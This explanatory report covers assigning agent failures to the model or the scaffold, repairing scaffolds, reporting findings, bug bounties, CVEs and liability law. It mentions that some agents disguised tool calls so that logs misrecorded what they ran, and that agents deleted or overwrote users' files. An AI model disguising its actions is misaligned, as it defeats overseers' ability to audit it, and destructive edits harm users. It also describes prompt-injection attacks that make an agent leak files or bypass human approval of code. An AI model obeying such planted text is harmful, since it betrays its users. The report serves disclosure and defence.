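### Why a better score doesn't confirm the diagnosis

Without its diagnosis step, HarnessFix worked from plain summaries of the traces and achieved 22% to 45% of the full gain. Meta-Harness, a rival system that searches for better scaffold code without first locating the fault, achieved 59% to 78%, but used far more tokens. Careful diagnosis seems to help, but a scaffold can improve without it, because general improvements, such as clearer error messages, can prevent many failures that nobody has correctly explained.

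HarnessFix also changed several parts of the scaffold at once, including all seven layers on SWE-bench Verified, so the overall gain can't show which changes mattered. Its diagnoses agreed with human annotators on the responsible step in 85% of 80 failed runs, but the annotators' labels are themselves judgements about what caused each failure.

Small gains may also be due to chance. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, reports on an experiment at Shandong University that ran five coding models in three scaffolds. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the result on 13% of tasks, or about six, and so did rerunning the same agent. If six results change at random, a net gain of two or three tasks, or roughly 5 points, is not unusual. An integrator who repairs an agent and sees a 5-point improvement after rerunning a small test suite once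 therefore has little evidence that the repair worked.

As with an ablation, counting the specific error that the repair should prevent is more informative than measuring the overall score. In the payment case, the error is a run that finishes without a payment request. If the overall score rises but the number of these runs stays the same, the repair helped for some other reason.

### Do the repairs carry over to other models?

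Chen and colleagues took the scaffold that HarnessFix had repaired for GPT-5 mini on GAIA and ran four other models in it. Their main results for the same models are higher, apparently because there HarnessFix repaired the scaffold for each model separately:

| Percentage solved on GAIA | Original scaffold | Repaired for GPT-5 mini | Repaired for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 84.4 |
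| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.9 | 66.7 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 63.3 | 72.8 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.4 | 78.3 | 83.9 |

Every model improved, so some of the repairs probably fixed faults that affected them all, such as unsupported document formats. But the borrowed scaffold gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only about a third of the gain that its own repairs did, and Gemini about three-fifths. These fractions are rough because they come from 60 test tasks, but an integrator who changes models will probably keep only part of the benefit of earlier repairs.

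### HarnessForge

*HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) repairs the model as well as the scaffold. In each of three rounds, GPT-5.5 reads failed runs and assigns the faults to planning, action or memory. It then proposes eight new versions of the scaffold, and tests on increasingly large sets of tasks narrow these to the best two. HarnessForge then trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights for the model, to suit each remaining scaffold. The training examples are the successful runs from those tests, so this step needs no new runs.

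The ablation below used Qwen3-4B. ToolHop tests chains of tool calls, and SearchQA tests questions that require several documents.

| Score after three rounds | ToolHop | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 41.0 | 34.3 |
| Only the model changes | 46.7 | 37.0 |
| Only the scaffold changes | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| Both change | 52.8 | 42.0 |

Changing the scaffold helped more than training the model, and doing both helped most. On ToolHop, the two separate gains add up to 14.9 points, more than the 11.8 points from doing both, so either repair alone could probably have prevented some of the failures. With only 195 tasks, though, the difference could also be due to chance. These results don't show whether GPT-5.5's fault reports were right, because keeping the best two of eight candidates would tend to raise the score even if the reports were wrong, as long as some of the edits happened to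 help.

The finished repairs also depended on each other. On API-Bank, a set of 114 tool-use tasks, the original model and scaffold succeeded 69.3% of the time, and the final model and scaffold 77.2%. The final scaffold averaged 71.9% with earlier versions of the model, and the final model averaged 71.1% in earlier scaffolds. An integrator who replaces a model tuned this way could therefore lose much of the benefit of the scaffold repairs too.

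The process needed fewer runs because it reused the successful ones. It took about 12,000, compared with 45,600 when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead. They tested only two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, so a leading model might gain much less from either kind of repair.

### When a better model makes a repair unnecessary

Context resets helped Sonnet 4.5, which tended to stop early. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same scaffold, the model didn't stop early, so the resets were no longer useful.

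Other parts of a scaffold remain useful longer. An engineer at Anthropic built a scaffold for creating whole applications, with separate agents to plan, code and test. The engineer first tried simplifying it drastically, but the results got worse and it was unclear which parts mattered, so the next step was to remove one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the scaffold no longer needed to divide the work into short stages, but removing the planner still led to applications with fewer features. The tester was a waste of money on tasks the model could do reliably, but it still caught missing features in harder ones. In a music program, for example, it found that the record button did not record.

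In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, Jain (2026) measured how extra support affected a stronger model and a cheaper one. Agents running in Codex built the same web service from a detailed description, ten times with support and ten times without. The support consisted of formal specifications, worked examples and tools for checking work in progress. A run succeeded only if the finished service passed all 178 tests in a separate acceptance suite.

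GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 10 of 10 runs both with and without the support, but each run cost $2.68 with it and $0.41 without it. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 10 of 10 runs with the support and 3 of 10 without it. If the support made no difference to Luna, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. The result for Sol is less conclusive, because 10 successes in 10 runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

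Luna's failures were small. Every failed run passed at least 144 of the tests, according to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a summary of the experiment by an AI agent called Foma. In one failed run, the program looked for a password under the name ORDER_API_API_KEY instead of ORDER_API_KEY. Either a stronger model or more support would have repaired these failures, so the choice depends on cost. Luna with support cost $0.27 per run, a third less than Sol without support. However, the experiment covered only one task and can't separate the effect of the specifications from that of the checking tools.

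A comparison by the finance company Ramp covers more models. Ramp ran coding models in their vendors' own scaffolds and in a generic one that offered only a command line. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, lists the three models that lost most in the generic scaffold and the three that lost least, with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index:

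| Model | Index | Own scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across 13 models, those with higher index scores tended to lose less, but the index explained only 30% of the variation in losses. Chance alone would produce a relationship this strong about 5% of the time. Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, yet Terra lost 9 points more. The pattern fits Arjmandi's finding that neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 did clearly better on average in its vendor's scaffold. But Terra, a newer OpenAI model than GPT-5.5, lost almost 10 points, so an integrator can't assume a recent model will do well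 in every scaffold.

Gaps between scaffolds can also close over time. On a benchmark that measures how much of a product plan an agent carries out, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77% in Claude Code and 93% in the coding product Cursor. In *Harness as a Service*, danjcleary repeated the test with Opus 4.8 and found a gap of 0.2 points. The newer model may have needed less help, but both products could also have changed between the tests.

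### Which repairs to keep when the model changes

An integrator should therefore retest each repair when the model changes, ideally by switching off one at a time. A repair is worth keeping if

$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance per run of the failure without the repair, $L$ is the cost of one failure, and $c$ is the cost of the repair per run, including delays and blocked work. Suppose a repair costs €0.02 per run, and a new model reduces the failure it prevents from 5% of runs to 0.01%. If each failure means redoing a summary at a cost of €1, the benefit falls from 5 cents per run to a hundredth of a cent, and the integrator should remove the repair. If each failure leaks a customer file at a cost of €50,000, the repair is still worth €5 per run.

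Testing can rarely show that a costly failure is rare enough to ignore. Even after 1,000 runs without a leak, the leak rate could still be 0.3%, which would cost €150 per run on average in this example. The integrator should therefore keep an enforced limit on serious harm, such as the list of approved recipients, even if the new model passes every test without it.

Anthropic built such a limit into its own agents in a way that doesn't depend on the model being weak. Code written by Claude used to run in the same container that held the access tokens for other services, so an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read them. Anthropic moved the tokens out of that code's reach, and a separate proxy now fetches them whenever Claude calls an outside tool. Anthropic could have narrowed the tokens' permissions instead, but that would have relied on a guess about what Claude couldn't do with a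 limited token.

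## Reporting a finding to the model provider, the integrator or both

Many findings come from people who can't repair any part of the agent, such as customers and outside security researchers. They have to persuade the provider, the integrator or the supplier of a tool to act. If they report to the wrong company, it may reply only that the fault lies elsewhere. Four tests help them choose the recipient, and integrators can use the same tests to decide whether to pass a customer's complaint to the provider.

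### Four tests

Suppose a researcher notices that the mail assistant forwards files when an email contains hidden instructions. Using a test account and a dummy file, the researcher would:

1. Repeat the attack in the product and count how often the file leaks.
2. Run the same model in a minimal scaffold, with the same request, email and tool definitions, and count how often it proposes the leak.
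3. Repeat the attack in the product with a second model.
4. Return to the original model, correct the suspect component and repeat the attack. Here that means limiting the send tool to approved recipients.

The minimal scaffold needs a send tool, even if it only records the request. Without one, the model couldn't attempt the leak, and the test would miss any fault in the model.

| Same model, minimal scaffold | Second model, same product | Component corrected | Send the finding to |
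|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Fails | The provider |
| Fails | Passes | Passes | The provider and the integrator |
| Fails | Fails | Passes | The integrator first, then the providers of both models |
| Passes | Fails | Passes | Whoever supplies the component, either the integrator or a tool supplier |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | The integrator, with a copy to the provider, because the failure depends on the pair |

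The mail assistant's leak belongs in the second row if a more resistant model and a restricted send tool would each have prevented it. If the model passes in the minimal scaffold but correcting the suspected component doesn't help, the researcher probably suspected the wrong one. If the agent fails every test, the researcher should check the grader and the environment before sending a report.

Testing a change with only a few runs can put a finding in the wrong row. At the 7.2% leak rate from the earlier example, a change that had no effect would still pass all 20 of 20 runs about 22% of the time, but all 60 of 60 runs only about 1% of the time.

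### When the tests are inconclusive

Outsiders can often complete only the first test, because they can't see the product's system prompt or change its model. They should then report to the integrator, who can obtain more of the trace and run the other tests. The report should describe the cause as undetermined and list the tests already done, since a confident but wrong diagnosis gives the integrator a reason to close the report. It makes sense to send the provider a copy if the same failure appears in another product that uses the same model. If the failure is already harming people, the reporter shouldn't wait for any of these tests before reporting it.

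Reporting a finding to two companies can conflict with confidentiality rules. Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 asks reporters not to disclose a vulnerability to any third party until they have Anthropic's written confirmation, but it allows them to report similar flaws in other companies' services. A researcher whose finding involves both Claude Code and another company's tool should therefore use the first report to ask for permission to inform the tool's supplier. Each company should also know who else has the report, so that none publishes the details before the others have a fix.

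### What each recipient needs

| | Provider | Integrator | Tool supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | Exact model version, host and settings | Product version or date, chosen model and permission mode | Version of the tool |
| Record of the failure | Full context at the decision, and the model's reply | Trace of the whole run, including the planted text | The exact call and its result |
| Tool definitions | As the model received them | As configured, with the approvals in force | As published, with any changes |
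| Counts | Harmful proposals out of all replays, in each scaffold tested | Failed runs out of all runs, before and after the correction | Failures out of all scripted calls |

The model's exact reply matters to the integrator too. Chen and colleagues recommend that tests preserve or imitate the output that triggered a bug, so developers can check a repaired scaffold without waiting for the model to repeat its mistake.

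A report should count the runs in which nothing went wrong as well as the failures, so that the recipient has a rate to reproduce, such as "leaked customer files in 9 of 60 runs." Traces may contain private data, which the reporter should replace with invented names and files. The model might respond differently to the edited text, so the reporter should then rerun the test and send the new results.

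### A portable record of the scaffold

Much of this evidence is hard to assemble after a failure because few products record their configuration in one place. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record with five parts: what the integrator released, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of a run, any important changes during the run, and the configuration and outcome at the end. For each change, the record would give the old and new values, who requested and authorised it, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it.

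If the mail assistant began leaking files on a Tuesday, a record like this might show that an administrator had switched off the list of approved recipients on Monday, or that the product had moved to a new model. Either change would suggest which test to run first. Gertler and colleagues tried filling in the record for Claude Code from its public documentation. They could complete the release fields, but the product had no dedicated record of a run's starting configuration or of changes made during the run.

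Integrators may regard their scaffold's design as a trade secret, so the proposal lets them publish a description and show the prompts and code only to authorised reviewers. Gertler and colleagues expect adoption to come mainly from leaderboards that require the record and from large customers that refuse to buy without it.

The record could also be wrong, because an agent that can disable an approval step might also be able to leave that change out of the log. Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident, which found that agents had disguised some tool calls so that the recorded commands differed from those executed. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained such disguises, all small in scale. The log therefore needs to be kept where the agent can't alter it, and someone has to compare it with independent observations of what the system did.

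### What the companies accept

Written policies mostly sort findings by their consequences, not by whether the model or the scaffold caused them. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for harms that don't meet the usual definition of a security flaw (OpenAI, 2026). Google started a reward programme for AI products in October 2025. It accepts reports of prompt injections that email an attacker a summary of someone's messages, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the programme's exclusions. As of November 2024, Microsoft had a severity table for flaws in AI systems.

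| | Model behaviour alone | Prompt injection | Product flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Excludes jailbreaks, apart from occasional private contests | Accepts attacks that hijack a victim's agent at least 50% of the time | Sends unauthorised access to a separate security programme |
| Anthropic | Excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements, but takes reports at a separate address | Has no rule that mentions it by name | Accepts flaws in code and infrastructure |
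| Google | Excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems | Accepts harmful actions and data theft, but not attacks that only affect content | Accepts flaws such as unauthorised use of server features |
| Microsoft | Assesses content separately | Rates theft of another user's data as critical, or as important if the victim has to click something | Uses its ordinary security ratings |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives two practical reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty program. They usually affect only the user's own session, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. At least one Microsoft bounty has also excluded prompt injections that affect only the attacker.

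OpenAI's 50% threshold makes reports easier to confirm, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. An email that hijacks an agent 20% of the time would compromise about 200 of 1,000 recipients. Ten attempts are also too few to show whether an attack meets the threshold, because an attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of them.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the wording of a report could affect where it goes. "Claude obeyed a hidden instruction" sounds like a complaint about the model's responses, which the policy excludes, while "the send tool accepts any recipient" describes a flaw in code. If tests support both statements, the report should include both. Problems with the model itself go to the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement. The disclosure policy also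 excludes systems that other companies operate, so a report of a flaw in another integrator's product should go to that integrator, even if the product runs on Claude.

Some bounties cover only a particular model in a particular product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biological safety questions, but only in the desktop version of Codex.

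The user's settings can also matter. Claude Code has a mode that accepts file edits automatically, and other software may then run the edited files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who switched the mode on. Responsibility was more mixed when GPT-5.6 deleted users' files. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), this happened mostly when Codex had full access and no sandbox, and the model mistakenly deleted the user's home directory while trying to set up a temporary directory. A report that left out the access mode would have made this look like a fault of the model alone.

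### Vulnerability identifiers

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each publicly listed software flaw a number, so that customers can check whether their version is affected. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that these numbers should normally go to the software around a model, because a CVE should help users find and fix a specific flaw, whereas all models are susceptible to hostile prompts. NVIDIA compares the model to a database that is working as designed when it runs a malicious query that an application failed to filter. It makes one exception, for models deliberately trained to contain a backdoor.

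The comparison is a better argument about repair than about cause. Databases are supposed to run the queries they receive, but providers train models to resist planted instructions, and some succeed far better than others. But at least one attack succeeded against every model in the hijacking contest that CAISI described, so a CVE for each susceptible model would give integrators little help in choosing a safer one. A CVE for an application can at least direct them to a patched version.

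Flaws in suppliers' tools can receive identifiers too. The vulnerability database GCVE lists one in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package that integrators can add to their own agents. A crafted prompt could pass a setting through one tool to another and so bypass the step where a human approves code before it runs. Integrators could fix the flaw by upgrading to version 0.8.5, without changing the model.

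A separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration, classifies flaws by type. Its entry *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* covers products that build prompts in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing outside data from the developer's instructions. The weakness is defined as a fault in how the prompt is built, but the entry also lists training as a stage at which it can arise. The label is not always reliable. One of the 32 vulnerabilities filed under it is a flaw in an IBM operating system that involves an ordinary library call, with no mention of a language model, so counting these vulnerabilities would be a poor way to estimate how common prompt injection is.

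### A patch for a flaw that depended on the model

CVE-2026-136267, published on 25 November 2026 and listed under the same Common Weakness Enumeration entry, concerns Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted coding agent. An attacker could prepare content that the agent would repeat to the user. Kiro Web did not properly separate data from markup when it processed the repeated text, so the attacker could run commands in the user's development environment. The attack worked only with certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3-coder-next.

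Under the four tests, the result depended on the model, but Amazon sensibly patched the product, and its customers didn't need to do anything. Models ordinarily repeat text, and users often want them to. Processing that text safely in the product protects users whichever model they choose, while retraining would have required several providers to act.

The public record lists only Kiro Web as an affected product and mentions the models in the description. An integrator using GLM-5 in a different product could easily overlook the record, even if that product handles repeated text in the same unsafe way. The record doesn't give the named models' failure rates or explain why they were susceptible. With that information, the providers could judge whether their models had a weakness worth correcting.

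### How reports stall

In their study of 255 bugs that depended on both the model and the scaffold, Chen and colleagues also recorded how developers responded:

| Developers' response | All bugs | Model ignored instructions | Unexpected tool arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged a change to the scaffold | 62 | 11 | 22 |
| Attributed the problem to the model | 39 | 22 | 5 |
| Took part, but gave no clear target for repair | 116 | 24 | 28 |
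| Did not take part | 38 | 10 | 7 |

Developers usually changed the scaffold when there was an obvious check to add, such as rejecting an undefined file path. They were more likely to blame the model when it had ignored an instruction. Users favoured scaffold repairs more often than developers did, and wrote code changes for 114 of the bugs, but developers had merged only 43 of these.

The 62 merged changes show where developers made repairs, not how often the scaffold was at fault. The counting rules also tilt the results towards blaming the scaffold. If developers merged a change and also blamed the model, Chen and colleagues counted only the change. The study included issues from LangChain and CrewAI only if they already had a linked code change, which probably raised the total further.

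In Codex issue 5807, a user and an OpenAI developer disagreed about whether to fix a problem in the scaffold or the model. The user reported that Codex had overwritten their changes to a file without asking, and suggested that the scaffold record the file's version and check it before applying an edit. The developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level." The user suggested other workarounds but had received no further answer when Chen and colleagues finished their paper.

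The developer may have been right that a version check wasn't enough, because an agent with a command line, for example, can change a file without using the edit tool. But users can't retrain the model, so the reply left them with nothing to do but wait. Results from the attempted repair, such as the number of overwrites with and without the check, would have helped. If the check stopped most of them, it would have been worth keeping while OpenAI worked on the model. If it stopped few, OpenAI could have used the remaining traces to see what to correct.

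### Proposals for shared disclosure

In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook of common rules for when flaws in AI products, including prompt injection, should receive CVE identifiers. The drafting group thought most problems arise in applications, not in the models themselves. Board members also supported publishing worked examples, which would help with cases like Kiro Web's.

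Better rules won't help much if nobody has time to read the reports. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record concern that AI tools are increasing the number of reported vulnerabilities. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would give leading AI companies a formal role in assigning identifiers to flaws their systems find. The pilot is meant to keep the records accurate and coordinated, and it covers flaws found by AI whether or not those flaws are in agents. Anthropic already closes AI-written reports that lack a working demonstration.

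These measures don't settle disputes in which a provider and an integrator each blame the other. At the same 2025 meeting, the CVE Board discussed disputed records in general. Some participants wanted a panel with several perspectives to make a final decision. Others preferred the existing policy, under which a record includes both sides' positions and readers decide how to respond. For an agent, the existing policy would let an integrator add a safeguard while the dispute continues, provided the record includes the test results and the exact versions of the model and scaffold.

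## Legal responsibility of providers and integrators

When a provider and an integrator blame each other for a failure, a court may have to decide who pays. A company is rarely liable for harm it did nothing to cause, but courts don't set liability by measuring how much of the harm each company caused. The mail assistant's leak needed both an obedient model and an open send tool, so no experiment could determine how a judge should split the loss.

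A court will also ask what each company owed and to whom. An integrator that sells the assistant to an accountancy firm has contractual duties to that firm, while the provider may never have dealt with it. Control matters because the integrator could have restricted the send tool, and usually only the provider could have retrained the model. Foreseeability matters because companies are expected to guard against known dangers, such as hidden instructions in emails. Contracts can then move the loss from one company to another, regardless of who caused it. A claimant who can't get the trace may also be unable to prove something the integrator's engineers know.

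In many US states, juries divide damages among the defendants by percentage. They can consider how badly each defendant behaved as well as how strongly its conduct contributed to the harm, so two faults that were equally necessary for the harm can lead to very different shares.

### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and regulators enforce it. It gives injured people no right to compensation, though a breach can help them win a claim under other laws.

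The Act uses "provider" more broadly than engineers do. A company that trains a general-purpose model is the provider of that model, and a company that sells a product built on it is the provider of an AI system. This section calls the first company the "model provider" and the second the "integrator". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work, such as the accountancy firm.

| | Model provider | Integrator | Deployer |
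|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Document the model and inform integrators about its capabilities and limitations | For high-risk systems, manage risks, test, document and keep logs | For high-risk systems, follow the instructions, arrange human oversight and keep logs |
| Status in December 2026 | Already apply | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |

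The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. High-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the amendments did not postpone the duties of model providers. Most transparency duties have applied since August 2026.

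An ordinary mail assistant is probably not high-risk, so its integrator has few duties under the Act even after 2027. The high-risk rules would not require the integrator to restrict the send tool.

### What the companies must tell each other

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires model providers to give integrators documentation that provides a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to protection for trade secrets. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risks", a category for the most powerful models.

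A tendency to obey planted instructions is surely a limitation, but Article 53 doesn't explicitly require the provider to publish a failure rate. An integrator would learn much less from a general warning about prompt injection than from a failure rate measured with a send tool.

For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 25* requires an integrator and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the integrator will receive. This rule covers suppliers of models and tools, except open-source tools. The July amendments added fines for breaking it, but Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act.

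CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles. For example, the mail assistant might use a model fine-tuned by one company, servers owned by another, and a calendar tool from a third.

Supervision also depends on who made the system and the model. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, has sole charge of systems made by the same company or group of companies as their model. A product like Codex or Claude Code could therefore have one supervisor for both. If different companies made the mail assistant and its model, a national authority would normally supervise the assistant, so two regulators might have to work out together where the failure arose.

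### When a modification makes someone a provider

A company can take on a provider's duties by changing either the system or the model, and the tests differ.

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes another system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the accountancy firm adapted the mail assistant to rank job applicants, the firm would probably become the provider of the adapted system. The integrator would then have to give the firm documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses in advance.

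An integrator that modifies a model becomes a model provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that the usual sign of such a change is that it took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Building a scaffold involves no training, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computing power than that, so most integrators will never become model providers.

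The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that its guidelines on model providers apply only to the AI Act, so a company below this threshold can still be liable to pay compensation for a defective product.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but one that is substantially modified later, including by a software update, can count as a new product. Replacing the model in an existing agent might be such a modification if it increased the risk in a way the original risk assessment had not foreseen.

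Member states have until the same date to put the directive into national law. They may make the rules stricter or looser only where the directive allows it. But claimants will still sue under national statutes, and a late or incomplete statute could complicate early cases.

The directive expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. A model that an integrator accesses over the internet would very probably count as a component of the agent. The integrator is liable for defects in the whole agent, including its components, and the model provider is also liable if the model's defect made the agent defective.

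An injured person can therefore sue the integrator without proving whether the model or the scaffold was at fault. If the provider and the integrator are both liable, the injured person can recover the full amount from either, and the company that pays can then try to recover some of it from the other. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what either company owes the injured person.

A company isn't responsible for a component just because its product can connect to it. If users can plug any model into a scaffold, the scaffold's maker may not be liable for a faulty model. A developer who releases free software outside any commercial activity is exempt, which can leave the integrator as the only company to sue.

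#### The design defence

A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. The mail assistant's model provider would cite the unrestricted send tool as such a design defect.

The tests for deciding where to send a report would be useful evidence here. The defence looks strong if the model ignores planted instructions in other scaffolds but follows them in this one, perhaps because the integrator labelled every email as trusted. It looks weak if the model follows them in every scaffold and comparable models rarely do. In the original leak, either a better model or a restricted send tool would have prevented the harm, and the directive doesn't specify how the defence applies there.

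A product is legally defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the existence of a better product isn't enough to show this. Evidence from a model swap that model B leaks less often than model A would support a claim, but the claimant would still need to show that model A's leak rate was unacceptable.

#### Easier proof

Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which for an agent would include traces. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

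Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, and the company can still rebut the presumption. A missing logging function can also lead to a presumption of defectiveness if the law required the system to have one. Gertler and colleagues note that the AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, so this could matter once those duties apply.

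#### Harm outside the directive

These rules do not cover the mail assistant's leak. They apply to death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not to privacy breaches or purely financial losses. They also exclude property used only for work and any data used for work. A person whose family photos are deleted by an agent may have a claim, but a company whose customer files were leaked or deleted does not.

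The EU had planned a separate law to help people bring other claims over harm from AI. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Victims of a leak must therefore rely on data protection law, contracts and each country's ordinary rules on negligence.

### The United States, Canada and India

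In the United States, most of these claims depend on state law. To prove negligence, a claimant must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused foreseeable harm. Product liability can be easier to prove, but it applies only to products. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the line between products and services as unsettled and places agents on both sides of it.

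Many US courts look to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, to decide when the maker of a component is liable. Under it, the maker is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker helped substantially to build it into a product and doing so made the product defective. A provider that only sells access to its model would be harder to hold liable under the second rule than one whose engineers helped design the scaffold.

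In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company and Google over the suicide of her son, who had used the company's chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against both, including a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the component was defective.

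Another case, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, is pending. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) presents it as a test of whether existing law can hold companies accountable for what their models and agents do. But it describes OpenAI as also operating the agents, so the case may not settle how to divide a loss between separate companies.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The decision suggests that a company can't escape its duty to customers by blaming its software. However, it doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't consider whether the chatbot's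 maker should share the loss.

India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 allows product liability claims against manufacturers, service providers and sellers, so part of the American argument over products and services does not arise there.

### What contracts can change

An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses from certain claims. OpenAI's business terms, as they stood in 2025, indemnified customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property. Customers indemnified OpenAI against claims arising from the applications they built. Terms like these wouldn't help the integrator after a leak, and the integrator might have to reimburse the provider. Because terms change, the version the companies had agreed to is the one that matters.

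Contracts often limit liability too. Suppose an agent destroys a private user's data in the EU, and the user wins €10,000 from the integrator. A court decides that the provider should bear 70% of the loss, or €7,000, but the contract limits the provider's liability to €2,000. If the limit is valid, the integrator recovers €2,000 and bears €8,000, although the court held it responsible for only €3,000.

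The limit doesn't bind the user, who could have recovered the full €10,000 from the provider instead. The directive forbids companies from contracting out of their liability to injured people, but it lets an integrator agree not to pursue a small software supplier for its share. This exception protects small toolmakers but probably not leading model providers.

### The mail assistant under two sets of facts

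Suppose an accountancy firm in the EU uses the mail assistant, and the assistant sends a client's file to an attacker. The client may have a data protection claim against the firm. The firm would look to its contract with the integrator, and the integrator to its contract with the provider.

#### The provider warned integrators

In the first version, the provider disclosed in its documentation that the model followed planted instructions in 10% of tests, and it advised integrators to restrict any tool that sends data. The integrator did not restrict the send tool.

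The integrator knew about the danger and could have prevented the leak with a list of approved recipients, so the firm has a good argument that the integrator failed to take reasonable care. The integrator would also struggle to recover its loss from the provider, because the provider had described the model accurately.

But a warning doesn't always protect the provider. If the assistant had deleted a private user's photos instead, the Product Liability Directive could apply, and under that directive a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The provider could still use the warning to support its design defence, because the integrator had ignored advice about how to build the product.

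#### The provider promised resistance

In the second version, the contract said the model would follow planted instructions in no more than 1% of runs on a named test. The true rate was 10%, and the integrator, relying on the promise, left the send tool open.

The integrator now has a good claim for breach of contract, subject to any limit on liability. To prove the breach, it needs the result of the named test, not an estimate of how much the model contributed to the leak. A vague promise that the model was "robust" would be much harder to enforce. In the United States, the integrator might also claim that the provider carelessly gave it false information. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for agents, cites the section of an earlier *Restatement* that covers such claims.

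The promise protects the integrator less against the firm, which was not a party to it. Even a 1% rate would mean about ten harmful proposals for every 1,000 malicious emails that reached the model. The firm could reasonably argue that a careful integrator would have used the available recipient list rather than accept that risk to customer files. The integrator might therefore have to compensate the firm and then recover some or all of the money from the provider.

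### Where more of the responsibility should fall

The best argument for holding providers responsible is that one repair to a model can protect every product that uses it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of preventing a model from revealing sensitive training data, which is more reliable than asking each integrator to build a separate safeguard. Providers also tend to have more expertise and money than integrators, who depend on them for information about the model's weaknesses. If integrators paid for every failure, providers would have less reason to fix those weaknesses or disclose them.

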